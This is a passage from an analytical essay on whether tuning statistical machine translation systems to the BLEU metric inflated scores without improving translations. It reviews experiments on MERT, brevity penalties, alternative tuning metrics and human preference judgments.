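But research on syntax continued despite a few years of disappointing scores, and BLEU scores eventually reflected the progress. Marcu, Wang and colleagues (2006), in *SPMT*, used models with grammatical structure to beat a strong phrase-based system by 2.64 BLEU points and by 0.28 points on a human rating scale. The Arabic–English systems in the genre experiment were also syntax-based.

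Saphra and colleagues go further and argue that research on syntax and semantics in this period produced no lasting inventions. Google tested promising methods at large scale, yet its statistical system was still phrase-based when neural translation replaced it. On this account, the field lost little of value, because more data achieved the same gains as the linguistic methods. But if Google's tests also relied on BLEU, they are not independent evidence that the methods were useless.

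### Development on paraphrased references

An experiment from the neural period shows what selection by BLEU can miss. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), Freitag, Foster and colleagues rebuilt the winning English–German system from a 2019 competition and reconsidered its main design choices. They developed one version using BLEU with ordinary references and another using BLEU with references that linguists had paraphrased as much as possible. Human translators tend to follow the structure of the source, and the paraphrases were meant to give less credit to systems that do the same.

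The table shows BLEU on the test set at each stage. Scores against paraphrased references are much lower because a system is unlikely to produce the same unusual wording.

| Stage | Standard references | Paraphrased references |
|---|---|---|
| Basic system | 40.9 | 12.1 |
| Cleaner training data | 42.3 | 12.6 |
| Added machine-translated training data | 39.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on news | 41.1 | 13.6 |
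| Combining four models | 43.6 | 13.3 |
| Final version for standard references | 45.0 | 13.4 |
| Final version for paraphrased references | 39.8 | 13.7 |

Combining four models raised the BLEU score against standard references by 2.5 points but lowered the score against paraphrased references by 0.3, so Freitag and colleagues used the combination only in the version built for standard references. They suspect that combining models favors common, average wording on which all the models agree.

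The last step closely resembled statistical tuning. Each system produced its 50 best translations of a sentence and picked the one with the highest weighted sum of 23 model scores. MERT tuned the weights to ordinary BLEU for one version and to paraphrased BLEU for the other. This step accounts for 2.7 of the 5.2 points that separate the final versions on standard references, so tuning 23 weights was enough to change the score substantially.

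Professional linguists then compared the two versions on 1,000 sentences. On a quality scale that went up to 6, they gave the version developed on paraphrased references an average of 4.72 and the other version 4.27. They found the first more fluent in 63.8 percent of cases and the second in 27.2 percent. A team that looked only at ordinary BLEU would have rejected the version the linguists preferred.

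The examples suggest why. For "Tomorrow's a different beast", the version developed on ordinary references produced "Morgen ist ein anderes Biest", a word-for-word translation that makes little sense in German. The other version produced "Morgen ist alles anders" ("tomorrow everything is different"). The n-grams that contributed most to the first version's lead in ordinary BLEU were stock phrases such as "Er sagte, dass" ("he said that"), which a system is likely to match if it follows the English sentence structure.

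This is impressive evidence that standard BLEU was a poor guide, but it doesn't establish that optimizing BLEU made translations worse. The linguists rated only the two final versions, so the one developed on ordinary references may still have been better than the basic system, just by less than it could have been. The development texts also differed, since only one version's included text originally written in German. And the better version was also tuned to BLEU, with the same formula and method, so much of the fault seems to lie with the references.

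Earlier work by some of the same researchers produced similar mismatches. *A journey of MT research* (Freitag, 2022) describes a system that lost 3.6 BLEU points after an extra step meant to make its output more natural, while its human rating hardly changed (from 4.64 to 4.63). Another system, which favored naturally written training text, lost 3.1 BLEU points, while its human rating rose from 4.67 to 4.72. Freitag suggests returning to methods that earlier evaluations may have undervalued.

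Developers may not have followed BLEU as closely as the publication figures imply. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (2024) tracks the scores of translation systems over time and finds that BLEU rose less consistently than other metrics. If developers had relied on BLEU alone, we would expect it to have risen more consistently than the others.

The neural results also may not apply to statistical systems. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) proves a tradeoff between accuracy, as measured by metrics such as BLEU, and naturalness, meaning how closely a system's output as a whole resembles text originally written in the target language. For example, the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" indicates that the teacher is a woman. The translation "My teacher is nice" loses this, while "My female teacher is nice"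 keeps it but sounds odd.

The tradeoff between accuracy and naturalness applies only near the limit of what is possible. A system well short of that limit can improve in both at once. Flamich and colleagues use this to explain why optimizing for a metric like BLEU makes output more natural at first and less natural later. The German system of 2020 was probably close enough to the limit for a higher BLEU score to mean less natural output. A statistical system of 2005 that left out verbs was much further away, so tuning it to BLEU could have improved both accuracy and naturalness.

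## The case that tuning only set a few weights

Tuning left most of a translation system unchanged, so on the opposing view it did little harm. Och's 2003 system had eight weights, and later systems typically had up to about twenty. Researchers had already estimated the component models, which contained millions of phrase pairs and word-sequence counts, without using BLEU. The table of phrase pairs limited which translations the system could consider, and the language model favored ordinary English among them. The system then used the same weights for every sentence.

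So few weights can hardly encode the wording of a thousand references. Changing a weight so that the system writes "presidency" in one sentence, to match the reference, also changes hundreds of other sentences, and most of those changes won't match their references. If BLEU still rises on text not used for tuning, the new weights must have some general advantage.

Callison-Burch and colleagues accept BLEU for setting weights, tracking changes to a single system, and comparing systems that work in similar ways, but not for comparing radically different systems. Tuning seems to be the safest of these uses, since it compares a system only with itself under other weights.

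### How far the weights could move a system

Och, Gildea and colleagues measured how high BLEU could go without this restriction in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*. Their Chinese–English system listed its 1,024 highest-scoring candidate translations for each test sentence, and a program went sentence by sentence, picking the candidates that gave the best BLEU score. Each score below is an average of four scores, each computed against a different three of the test set's four references.

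| Translation | BLEU |
|---|---|
| The system's first choice | 28.3 |
| Picked using one reference, scored on the other three | 31.7 |
| Picked using all the references | 40.0 |
| Human translation | 35.8 |

With free choice, the program beat the human translators' BLEU score using only machine output. Most of the gain disappeared when it had not seen the references used for scoring. (The comparison exaggerates the drop a little, because one reference is a poorer guide than four.)

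Tuning weights allows much less freedom than this. Measured against all four references, free choice raised BLEU from 31.6 to 45.3. When the researchers added the best combination of their new features and tuned all the weights to BLEU, the score rose only to 32.9, a gain of 1.3 points out of a possible 13.7.

In *Minimum Error Training of Log-Linear Translation Models*, Cettolo and Federico checked for overfitting more directly. They tuned six weights of a Chinese–English system, starting from equal weights. On travel phrases, BLEU rose from 42.1 to 46.1, a relative gain of 9.6 percent. When they tuned the weights on the test sentences themselves, the gain was 12.8 percent, so even with the reference translations available, the six weights could add only about 1.3 more points.

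Changing the tuning criterion also had a limited effect on BLEU. Mauser, Hasan and Ney (2008), in *Automatic Evaluation Measures for Statistical Machine Translation System Optimization*, tuned a Chinese–English system to each of six criteria. On the 2005 NIST test set, the six versions scored between 33.2 and 35.9 BLEU. Gains from tuning to BLEU carried over from the development set to three later test sets, and most other metrics improved too, although some got slightly worse toward the end of tuning. Mauser and colleagues considered the six versions comparable in quality but reported no human ratings.

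The argument applies only to systems with few weights, and some systems came to have many more. Och and colleagues already suspected overfitting when they tuned many features at once. By 2009, Chiang and two coauthors had published "11,001 new features for statistical machine translation". With thousands of weights, tuning can respond to particular words and constructions, so the comparison with free choice is less reassuring.

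### Och's first results

The paper that introduced MERT is good evidence for both sides. Och tuned the same eight weights to several criteria and scored each version on the development set and on new text. The table gives BLEU, the output length in words, and the word error rate (WER, lower is better), which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into a reference.

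| Weights tuned to | Dev. BLEU | Dev. WER | Dev. words | Test BLEU | Test WER | Test words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of good translations | 12.2 | 70.7 | 10,382 | 11.3 | 68.0 | 21,933 |
| WER | 15.4 | 69.7 | 10,914 | 13.5 | 68.3 | 22,914 |
| WER ignoring word order (PER) | 17.2 | 71.9 | 11,671 | 15.2 | 70.2 | 24,399 |
| NIST score | 18.9 | 73.8 | 12,722 | 16.4 | 73.3 | 26,602 |
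| BLEU | 19.6 | 76.8 | 13,325 | 17.2 | 76.1 | 28,002 |

The first row is the older criterion that MERT replaced. The NIST score is a variant of BLEU that gives rare n-grams more credit.

Tuning to BLEU instead of the older criterion raised BLEU by 7.4 points on the development set and 5.9 on the test set, so about four fifths of the gain carried over to the test set. Tuning to PER, which ignores word order, raised test BLEU by 3.9 points, so most of the test gain did not depend on having BLEU as the target. The older criterion seems simply to have produced bad weights.

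But the word error rate got worse, by 6.1 points on the development set and 8.1 on the test set, while the output grew by 28 percent on both. Each row of the table shows a higher BLEU score and longer output than the row above it. A critic could read this as evidence that the system gained BLEU points by producing longer output.

The rise in WER is weak evidence that the translations got worse, because WER favors short output. Leaving out a doubtful word adds no more errors than getting it wrong, and it adds fewer if the word turns out to be superfluous. Och reported no human ratings that could show whether the translations got worse. He did acknowledge that tuning directly to a measure might exploit the measure's weaknesses and produce better scores without better translations.

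### How much of the gain came from length

Och's paper doesn't give the brevity penalties, but it is possible to estimate them. It lists 13,573 English words for the development set. If that was the reference length BLEU used, the penalty under the older criterion was

$$e^{\,1 - 13{,}573/10{,}382} \approx 0.74$$

and under BLEU tuning it was about 0.98. Dividing the penalties out of the scores leaves the precision part of BLEU, which rose from about 16.6 to 20.0. BLEU is a product of the two parts, so their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale:

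$$\frac{\ln(0.98/0.74)}{\ln(19.6/12.2)} \approx 0.6$$

About 60 percent of the gain then came from the brevity penalty. The same calculation for the test set, with a listed length of 26,489 words, gives about half.

These shares are probably too high. The listed length must be the length of one reference per sentence or an average, whereas BLEU uses the reference closest in length to the output or, in one common version, the shortest. When the output is as short as it was under the older criterion, the closest reference will often be short too. If the length BLEU used was 10 percent below the listed one, the brevity penalty's share falls to 37 percent on the development set and 21 percent on the test set.

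Even the points that did come from the brevity penalty weren't necessarily unearned. The older weights produced output nearly a quarter shorter than the listed length, and some of the content was presumably missing. To see what length alone could achieve, suppose a system adds words that match nothing in the references and leaves its existing matches intact. The precisions fall roughly in proportion to the output length c, so for output no longer than the reference length r,

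$$\text{BLEU} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{c}\, e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

This expression rises until c equals r, then falls because the penalty no longer applies and precision keeps dropping. Useless words therefore raise BLEU slightly when the output is too short. If the 2,943 extra words in Och's development output had all been useless, BLEU would have risen from 12.2 to about 12.7 instead of 19.6.

The precision part of BLEU rose even though the output grew by 28 percent, so the number of matching n-grams went up by roughly half. A shorter reference length would make that increase larger. The new weights therefore did much more than pad the text. But many of the new matches may have been commas and phrases like "of the", which would have raised the score more than they helped readers.

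### Tuning and output length

Later work confirmed that MERT closely controls translation length. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) split Arabic–English and Spanish–English development sets into parts with shorter and longer sentences, tuned a system on each part and translated new text. They measured verbosity, the number of words in a translation divided by the number in the source. The verbosity of the new translations correlated with that of the development references at between 0.95 and 0.98. If the references had 1.1 English words for each Arabic word, the tuned system produced about 1.1 as well, even if a good translation of the new text would have been longer or shorter.

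Guzmán and colleagues point out that verbosity often reflects the translator's style and need not be related to adequacy or fluency, but it can affect BLEU considerably. They tuned an Arabic–English system twice, once on the half of the development sentences with the wordiest references and once on the half with the tersest. On test sets with several references, the first version averaged 50.3 BLEU and the second 47.9. For Spanish–English the difference was only 0.3.

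They also tested PRO (pairwise ranking optimization), a tuning method that tries to put pairs of candidate translations in the order given by a sentence-level approximation of BLEU. PRO tends to produce translations that are too short, especially after tuning on short sentences. One Arabic–English experiment used a single reference per sentence, which removes the doubt about reference length that affects the estimate for Och's system.

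| PRO tuned on | Output length relative to reference | BLEU | Estimated BLEU without the brevity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest half of the sentences | 0.894 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Longest half of the sentences | 0.969 | 29.5 | 30.5 |

Here the brevity penalty accounts for the entire 2.1-point gain, and BLEU's precision component fell slightly. Nobody had improved a model or added a feature. Guzmán and colleagues worry that luck in choosing the development set can overshadow real advances, which is a problem for researchers who use BLEU to decide what to keep.

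A handful of weights can substantially change the length of the output. In the experiment by Mauser and colleagues, the average sentence had 31.8 words when they tuned the system to BLEU, 29.2 with TER and 27.4 with WER. The choice of target changed length by up to 16 percent, about twice its relative effect on BLEU. This doesn't make the longer translations worse. Output that is 10 percent shorter than the reference may well be missing something, and readers may prefer the version that is only 3 percent shorter.

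Cettolo and Federico's system had no separate word penalty among its six weights. That may be one reason its gains were so much smaller than Och's, although the two projects also started from different baselines.

### What a single weight can exploit

Length also poses a problem for the argument from the small number of weights. Having few weights prevents a system from fitting the quirks of particular references, because those differ from sentence to sentence. But a systematic flaw in the metric is the same in every sentence, so one setting of the weights can exploit it everywhere.

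If BLEU had no brevity penalty, very short output would score very well, and MERT could produce it by changing only the weight on the word penalty. The translations would be far too short to be useful, even though everything that is supposed to make tuning safe would be in place: the system would still have eight weights, its component models would be unchanged, and the higher score would carry over to unseen text.

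Milder versions of this problem occurred in practice. Guzmán and colleagues mention reports of "pathological verbosity" in systems tuned to METEOR, which rewards covering the reference. With BLEU itself, tuning the weight on the deletion rules described earlier was enough to make a system discard a tenth of the text.

The defense of tuning therefore also depends on BLEU's systematic flaws being mild in the directions in which the weights can move a system. This looks about right for total length. Adding useless words stops raising the score once the output is as long as the references, and a human translation is a reasonable guide to how long a translation should be. The brevity penalty is crude, but it puts the best score near a sensible length.

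The premise is less secure for grammar. Och and colleagues tried a range of features based on sentence structure and found no statistically significant gain in BLEU from any of them. One explanation they consider is that BLEU is not sensitive enough to grammar, which could both hide real improvements and mislead the tuning. If BLEU hardly responds to a feature, tuning may set its weight largely by chance. That wastes a useful feature, which is a different failure from actively favoring bad grammar.

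Missing content is a more serious concern, since BLEU counts all words equally. Standard systems had fewer opportunities to exploit this than systems with deletion rules. In the phrase-based approach that Mauser and colleagues describe, every source word had to belong to exactly one translated phrase, so the system couldn't skip a sentence. It could still lose a word by choosing a phrase pair that left it out, and the baseline system of Och and colleagues did tend to delete content words. Adding an old word-translation model that ignores word order seemed to correct this tendency. With that feature alone, tuning raised BLEU from 31.6 to 32.5, the largest gain they report from any single feature. In that case, at least, the weights that raised BLEU also seem to have kept more of the meaning.

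## Did people prefer the output of systems tuned to BLEU?

Neither Och nor Mauser and colleagues reported human ratings, but other researchers had judges compare translations from copies of one system, each tuned to a different metric. The copies had the same component models and differed only in their weights.

Most of these researchers wanted to know whether a newer metric would make a better target than BLEU, not whether Goodhart's law applied. But their experiments also help test the law. If tuning inflates BLEU, the BLEU-tuned copy of a system should score higher on BLEU than the other copy, but readers should either see no difference or prefer the other copy's translations.

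### Tuning to metrics that agreed better with people

By 2010 several newer metrics agreed with human judges better than BLEU did, which suggested that tuning to them might produce better translations. Cer, Manning and Jurafsky tested this in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization* (2010), using a Chinese–English system with 14 weights and an Arabic–English system with 16. They used MERT to tune each system to BLEU, the NIST score, WER, TER, several versions of METEOR, and TERp, an extension of TER that also gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases.

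The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of the first 200 sentences in a test set, they saw two machine translations and a human reference, and chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed what the reference said. Three workers judged each pair, and a weighted majority vote decided the result. The table shows eight of the comparisons that involved BLEU tuning, along with the BLEU-tuned system's lead in BLEU on the whole test set.

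| Source language | Other system tuned to | BLEU lead of the BLEU-tuned system | Sentences where people preferred the BLEU-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | TERp | 3.5 | 57.5% |
| Chinese | TERp, fitted to human judgments | 4.6 | 54.5% |
| Chinese | METEOR, ranking version | 1.1 | 54.5% |
| Chinese | METEOR, standard version | 1.8 | 47.5% |
| Arabic | METEOR, ranking version | 3.2 | 62.0% |
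| Arabic | METEOR, standard version | 4.9 | 54.5% |
| Arabic | TERp | 0.7 | 49.0% |
| Arabic | NIST score | −0.3 | 48.5% |

Only two of these preferences are statistically significant, the one over TERp in Chinese (p = 0.02) and the one over the ranking version of METEOR in Arabic (p below 0.001). Cer and colleagues made 25 comparisons, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. Only the Arabic result is strong enough to remain significant after accounting for this. The experiment was also too small to detect modest differences reliably. If people preferred one system 55 percent of the time, a test with 200 sentences would detect that preference only about a third of the time.

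Still, BLEU scores predicted people's preferences fairly well. In 9 of the 13 comparisons that involved the BLEU-tuned system, people preferred the system with the higher BLEU score, and the four exceptions were close to even. But the size of the lead was a poor guide to the strength of the preference. A lead of 4.9 points over a system tuned to one version of METEOR went with a weaker preference than a lead of 3.2 points over a system tuned to another.

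Some of the differences may come from luck in the tuning. When Cer and colleagues repeated the Chinese tuning five times from different starting points, the BLEU scores of the BLEU-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 0.3, compared with 2.5 for the TERp-tuned systems. Another TERp run might therefore have given the judges noticeably better or worse translations.

### Why a better evaluator can be a worse target

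METEOR was a good evaluator partly because, unlike BLEU, it considers recall, the share of the reference's words that the output matches. It combines single-word precision P and recall R as follows:

$$F = \frac{P \, R}{\alpha P + (1-\alpha) R}$$

METEOR combines precision and recall into a score, F, then lowers it if the matching words are scattered or out of order. Precision and recall count equally when α is 0.5, and F approaches plain recall as α approaches 1. METEOR's developers chose the ranking version's settings to match people's rankings of translations as closely as possible, which gave an α of 0.95.

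Suppose a reference has 20 words. One system writes 20 words and matches 12 of them, so its precision and recall are both 0.60, and its F score is 0.60 at any α. Another system writes 30 words and matches 14, which lowers precision to 0.47 but raises recall to 0.70. At an α of 0.95, the longer translation scores higher, at 0.68, even though 8 of its 10 extra words match nothing. At an α of 0.5, it scores lower, at 0.56.

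This weakness matters little when people use METEOR to compare finished systems. Most of those systems produce output of about the right length, so higher recall usually means the translation kept more of the content. But MERT can raise recall more easily by changing the word penalty so that the system produces longer output. Padding can raise BLEU scores too, but by much less.

Denkowski and Lavie (2011) measured the effect in *Meteor 1.3* by tuning a phrase-based Urdu–English system to BLEU, TER and several versions of METEOR, including a new one with balanced settings that they designed for tuning. They tuned the system three times for each metric and averaged the results. The scores below are for newswire text, and the METEOR column uses an older version of the metric.

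| Tuned to | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 23.7 | 72.5 | 50.5 |
| TER | 25.4 | 59.7 | 48.6 |
| METEOR, ranking version | 19.3 | 94.6 | 49.8 |
| METEOR, balanced version | 24.9 | 69.5 | 51.3 |

The output of the system tuned to the ranking version needed almost one edit for every word of the reference. Denkowski and Lavie explain that a metric biased toward recall leads the search to "pathological translations", which other metrics score poorly. They add that researchers design evaluation metrics to score the output of systems that were mostly tuned to BLEU.

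That last point affects how to read the correlation studies in which newer metrics beat BLEU. In most of the systems compared, MERT had searched for weights that exploited BLEU's flaws, while nobody had yet tuned to METEOR's flaws. Some of METEOR's advantage as an evaluator may therefore have come from not being the tuning target, which would be a mild Goodhart effect on BLEU. But METEOR's settings, unlike BLEU's, had also been fitted to human judgments, which is another obvious explanation for the advantage.

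The Arabic experiment is closer to a Goodhart failure of METEOR than of BLEU. Tuning to the ranking version of METEOR instead of to BLEU raised the system's score on that version from 68.1 to 69.3, but people clearly preferred the BLEU-tuned system.

Unlike WER, TERp counts moving a whole group of words as a single edit, which makes it fairer to translations that put a phrase in a different but acceptable place. But people found the systems tuned to TERp no better than those tuned to WER. Cer and colleagues suggest a different explanation for this result, which is that phrase-based systems lacked the features to make use of the refinement. Tuning to a metric that measures more differences between translations doesn't help if none of the system's weights affects those differences.

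### Targets that people preferred to BLEU

A year later, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng (2011) reported the opposite result in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation*. Their metric TESLA-M matches n-grams of up to three words, gives partial credit for synonyms, and divides an n-gram's weight by ten for each function word (such as "the" or "of") it contains. They used MERT to tune Joshua, a hierarchical system (one whose phrases can contain gaps for other phrases), separately to TESLA-M, to a more elaborate version called TESLA-F, to BLEU and to TER. For each of three source languages, four judges ranked the four resulting translations of 200 sentences.

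| Source language | BLEU lead of the BLEU-tuned system | Preferred BLEU tuning | Preferred TESLA-M tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.3 | 29.1% | 52.1% |
| Spanish | 3.9 | 31.0% | 50.6% |
| German | 4.1 | 28.1% | 36.9% |

The remaining judgments were ties. All three preferences are significant, and in each language people preferred the system that BLEU scored lower, as we would expect if tuning had corrupted BLEU. TESLA-M also gave the higher score to the system tuned to it, as one would expect, but the judges preferred that system too.

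Tuning to TESLA-M instead of BLEU changed the output for 90 percent of the French test sentences, although both systems used the same component models. Evidently, a system's output can vary widely even when tuning adjusts only a small number of weights.

Much of the difference was in length. Across the three languages, the BLEU-tuned systems averaged 22.4 words per sentence and the TESLA-M-tuned systems 26.6, while the human references averaged 22. Although the BLEU-tuned translations were closer to the references in length, Liu and colleagues found that they often seemed too short, and that the longer TESLA-M-tuned ones didn't seem too long. BLEU tuning tended to choose shorter paraphrases and drop function words. For example, it produced "without money" where TESLA-M tuning produced "without this money", and "but the expense of a debt" where TESLA-M tuning supplied the missing "at".

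The length of a human translation is an imperfect guide to how long a system's output should be, because a good translator can express a sentence compactly, whereas a clumsy system may need more words to convey the same content. A system tuned to match the translator's length may have to leave out words that readers need.

The result also complicates the explanation for METEOR's failure. TESLA-M weights recall four times as heavily as precision, which is close to the standard version of METEOR. Tuning to it also produced long output, but people liked that output. Recall-heavy metrics can evidently be good targets in some systems, perhaps if the additional words are useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that because TESLA-M gives function words very little weight, tuning left the language model free to put them where they sounded right.

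There are several reasons for caution. The systems learned from only 85,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs, at a time when large systems used millions, and their language model used sequences of only three words. The German judges agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Their kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.10, compared with 0.53 for French and 0.42 for Spanish.

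The BLEU scores also look odd. The BLEU-tuned systems scored between 0.50 and 0.56, which seems far too high for ordinary BLEU with one reference per sentence and so little training text. Their TER scores were around 0.6, but in the Urdu experiment a similar TER went with a BLEU score of only 0.25. If Liu and colleagues used an unusual version of BLEU, perhaps one that gave less weight to longer n-grams, their result is weaker evidence about ordinary BLEU tuning.

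### Tuning to meaning

A further reversal comes from MEANT, a metric that uses an automatic parser to work out who did what to whom in the output and in the reference, then measures how well the two accounts match. Lo, Addanki and colleagues (2013), in *Improving machine translation by training against an automatic semantic frame based evaluation*, tuned a Chinese–English system to MEANT, to BLEU and to TER. Two evaluators picked the most adequate of the three translations for 150 newswire sentences and 150 web forum sentences.

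| Text | Evaluator | Chose MEANT tuning | Chose BLEU tuning | Chose TER tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newswire | 1 | 55 | 37 | 22 |
| Newswire | 2 | 56 | 42 | 24 |
| Web forums | 1 | 59 | 47 | 28 |
| Web forums | 2 | 68 | 42 | 23 |

The evaluators judged the other sentences to be ties. Lo and colleagues report that MEANT's advantage over BLEU is significant at the 95 percent level on forum text but only at the 80 percent level on newswire. The BLEU-tuned system again had higher BLEU scores than the MEANT-tuned system, with 29.9 against 25.9 on newswire and 9.6 against 7.9 on forum text.

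The MEANT-tuned output lost four BLEU points but no adequacy, and may even have gained some, which is hard to reconcile with the view that BLEU reliably measures quality. But the evaluators judged only how much of the meaning survived, which is what MEANT was designed to measure, and the MEANT-tuned output may have read less well. It's also unclear what the evaluators were responding to, since the two newswire systems scored almost the same on MEANT itself, at 0.1676 and 0.1667.

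MEANT had an obvious flaw as a target because it gave a score of zero to any sentence its parser could not analyze. In *Can informal genres be better translated by tuning on automatic semantic metrics?*, Lo and Wu (2013) found that this happened to 229 of the 2,000 forum sentences in the development set, usually because the parser failed to recognize "is" or "are" as a main verb. About one sentence in nine therefore had no influence on the tuning, but the resulting weights were still usable. This supports part of the defense of BLEU tuning, since weights that depend on thousands of sentences can still be usable when the metric fails on some of them.

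### A metric designed for tuning

In *PORT*, Chen, Kuhn and Larkin (2012) set out to make a tuning target that took as little computation as BLEU but lacked some of its known flaws. Their metric, also called PORT, combines precision with recall and measures word order over long distances, which BLEU can't detect. It also includes the strict brevity penalty from the work on word-deletion rules and a matching penalty for sentences that are too long.

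Chen, Kuhn and Larkin (2012) tuned systems for several language pairs to BLEU and to PORT, a metric they had designed for tuning, and asked 14 colleagues to compare the translations into English. In 300 comparisons, people preferred PORT tuning 136 times and BLEU tuning 98 times, with 66 ties. PORT's advantage was largest for German (34 to 17) and for the Chinese system with more training data (69 to 46). For French, whose word order is close to that of English, BLEU tuning was slightly ahead, 17 to 14.

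Chen and colleagues excluded 4 of the 14 judges because their answers differed most from the others'. They also chose sentences that the systems had translated relatively well, because the judges objected to comparing two bad translations. Both choices could have affected the size of the preference, though neither obviously favors PORT.

Unlike tuning to TESLA-M or MEANT, tuning to PORT did not lower BLEU scores. On the test text, they were at least as high as with BLEU tuning for every language pair, and for Chinese they were 0.4 points higher, a significant difference. So BLEU scores broadly matched people's judgments of which system was better. BLEU tuning had not found the best available weights, even as measured by BLEU.

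In the Urdu experiment, too, tuning to TER gave a higher BLEU score on new text than tuning to BLEU did. Cer and colleagues' Chinese system scored 0.7 BLEU points higher when they tuned it to a version of BLEU that stops at three-word sequences. MERT often failed to find the weights that would score best on new text, so in practice systems were optimized for BLEU less strongly than the phrase "tuned to maximize BLEU" implies.

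Chen and colleagues also tried tuning to BLEU with the strict brevity penalty instead of the ordinary one, and the results were tied. The strict penalty had made a large difference to systems with deletion rules, so its lack of effect here suggests that standard systems gained little from the loophole it closes.

Other alternatives to BLEU won only modestly or made tuning very slow. Chen and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which people preferred tuning to LRscore, a metric that measures word order, in 52.5 percent of cases and BLEU tuning in 43.9 percent. Lo and colleagues mention a 2006 experiment in which tuning to a metric called QUEEN gave slightly preferable translations. Liu and colleagues describe a 2009 metric that checked whether the output and the reference implied each other. People preferred the resulting translations, but tuning on a data set of ordinary size would have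 taken an estimated 40 days.

### Tuning contests

Researchers who test their own metric against BLEU have some freedom to choose the system, the data and the judges. A 2011 contest at the Workshop on Machine Translation removed much of that freedom. The organizers gave six research groups the same Urdu–English system, a development set with four references per sentence and an implementation of MERT. Each group tuned the system's weights to its own metric, and the organizers added two systems tuned to BLEU, one with all four references and one with a single reference. People then compared the translations.

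The system tuned to BLEU with four references ranked first, judged at least as good as its rival in 79 percent of comparisons. The system tuned with a single reference was next at 77 percent, and five of the six challengers were between 68 and 76 percent. These percentages count ties as successes, and judges rated the two translations equal in 47 percent of comparisons, excluding those with the human reference. If only outright wins count, BLEU tuning, TESLA-F tuning and most of the others were practically level.

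In direct comparisons, judges preferred the output of BLEU tuning 32 percent of the time and that of TESLA-F tuning 19 percent of the time. Yet in the same workshop's study of translation from European languages into English, TESLA-F correlated much better with human rankings of systems, averaging 0.86 to BLEU's 0.69. The contest also included tuning to the balanced version of METEOR, which had beaten BLEU tuning on every automatic metric in its developers' own tests. Judges preferred its output 11 percent of the time, preferred that of BLEU tuning 9 percent of the time, and otherwise saw no difference.

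It's hard to say why TESLA won in one experiment and lost in the other. Urdu has a very different word order from English, the contest system used grammatical rules, and its development set had four references instead of one. The organizers also suspected that the translations were so poor that judges had trouble telling them apart. This would explain the many ties but not the 32 to 19 preference for BLEU tuning.

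A later contest, in 2015, covered translation between Czech and English in both directions. A system with the standard weights tuned to BLEU using MIRA came first of nine entries for Czech–English and finished in the top group for English–Czech. For Czech–English, the judgments did not reliably separate it from four other tuned systems, including one tuned to BLEU with MERT (WMT, 2015). A system tuned to METEOR was in the group below. All of these systems ranked behind several entries from the workshop's main competition, so the contest was again a test on fairly weak translations.

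One entry added about 1,000 sparse features, each of which applies only to particular words or constructions, and used MIRA to tune their weights, along with those of the standard features, to BLEU. Human judges scored its translations lower than the standard version's. But its BLEU score on the test set was also lower, which points to overfitting rather than Goodhart's law.

The systems in the contest differed only in their tuning, and their BLEU scores closely tracked human opinion. The correlation between BLEU and the human scores, calculated from the organizers' published tables, was about 0.94 for Czech–English and 0.95 for English–Czech. If tuning to BLEU had raised BLEU scores much without improving the translations, the BLEU-tuned systems would have had high BLEU scores but mediocre human scores, and the correlations would have been lower. In Czech–English, the system that people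 scored highest also had the highest BLEU score.

These correlations depend heavily on a few weak systems that ranked at the bottom in both human judgments and BLEU. Among the top five Czech–English systems, the same calculation gives a correlation of only about 0.3. That is unsurprising for only five systems whose BLEU scores were all within a quarter of a point of each other. In this contest, BLEU could identify badly chosen weights but was of little use for choosing among good ones.

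The workshop held the contest again in 2016, with a system trained on much more data. The entry tuned to BLEU with MIRA was again among the best.

### The missing comparison

All these experiments compare one tuned system with another. None includes a copy of the system with untuned weights, or with weights chosen by the older criterion that MERT replaced. No comparison of that kind using human judges seems to have been published, although it would have been the most direct test of whether tuning to BLEU made translations worse.

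One entry in the 2011 contest, tuned to a metric called ROSE, produced long and garbled output, possibly because of a programming error. Judges preferred the BLEU-tuned output 93 percent of the time and the ROSE output 1 percent of the time. Bad weights can evidently ruin a system whose component models are sound, so tuning does make a difference. The other entries often tied because BLEU and most of the other targets led to similarly acceptable weights.

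People probably would not have preferred output tuned to the older criterion. That output was very short in Och's experiment, and readers in the TESLA experiment found even output of normal length too short. But this is a guess, and researchers could easily have tested it. They needed only two sets of weights for one system and a few hundred sentences for people to judge, about as much work as a single row of the Mechanical Turk study.

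Human judgments show that tuning to BLEU sometimes produced worse translations than tuning to TESLA-M, MEANT or PORT, but they don't show whether it produced worse translations than not tuning to BLEU. Without that second comparison, we can't say confidently whether BLEU tuning meets Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

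## Did BLEU keep ranking systems as people did?

Strathern's version of the law is about whether BLEU still ranked different teams' systems correctly, which experiments with copies of one system can't show. To check, researchers gave each system a BLEU score and an average human score, then calculated how closely the two sets of scores agreed. They usually reported Pearson's correlation, which is 1 when the scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line, or Spearman's, which compares only the order of the systems. If tuning ruined BLEU as a measure, these correlations should have fallen after 2003.

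### Correlations before tuning

The IBM researchers who introduced BLEU tested it on five sets of English translations from Chinese, some by machines and some by people, and found a correlation of 0.99 with human judgments. Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, reported correlations between 0.94 and 0.99 in similar tests on Arabic, French and Spanish.

These figures probably overstate how well BLEU agreed with human judgments. Papineni had included human translations to cover the whole range of quality, and a metric that only scored them well above machine output would correlate strongly with human opinion. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, scored four machine systems using the same French–English data, from a 1994 evaluation by the US defense research agency DARPA. Without the human translations, BLEU's correlation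 with fluency was still 0.98, but its correlation with adequacy was only 0.59, compared with Papineni's 0.94.

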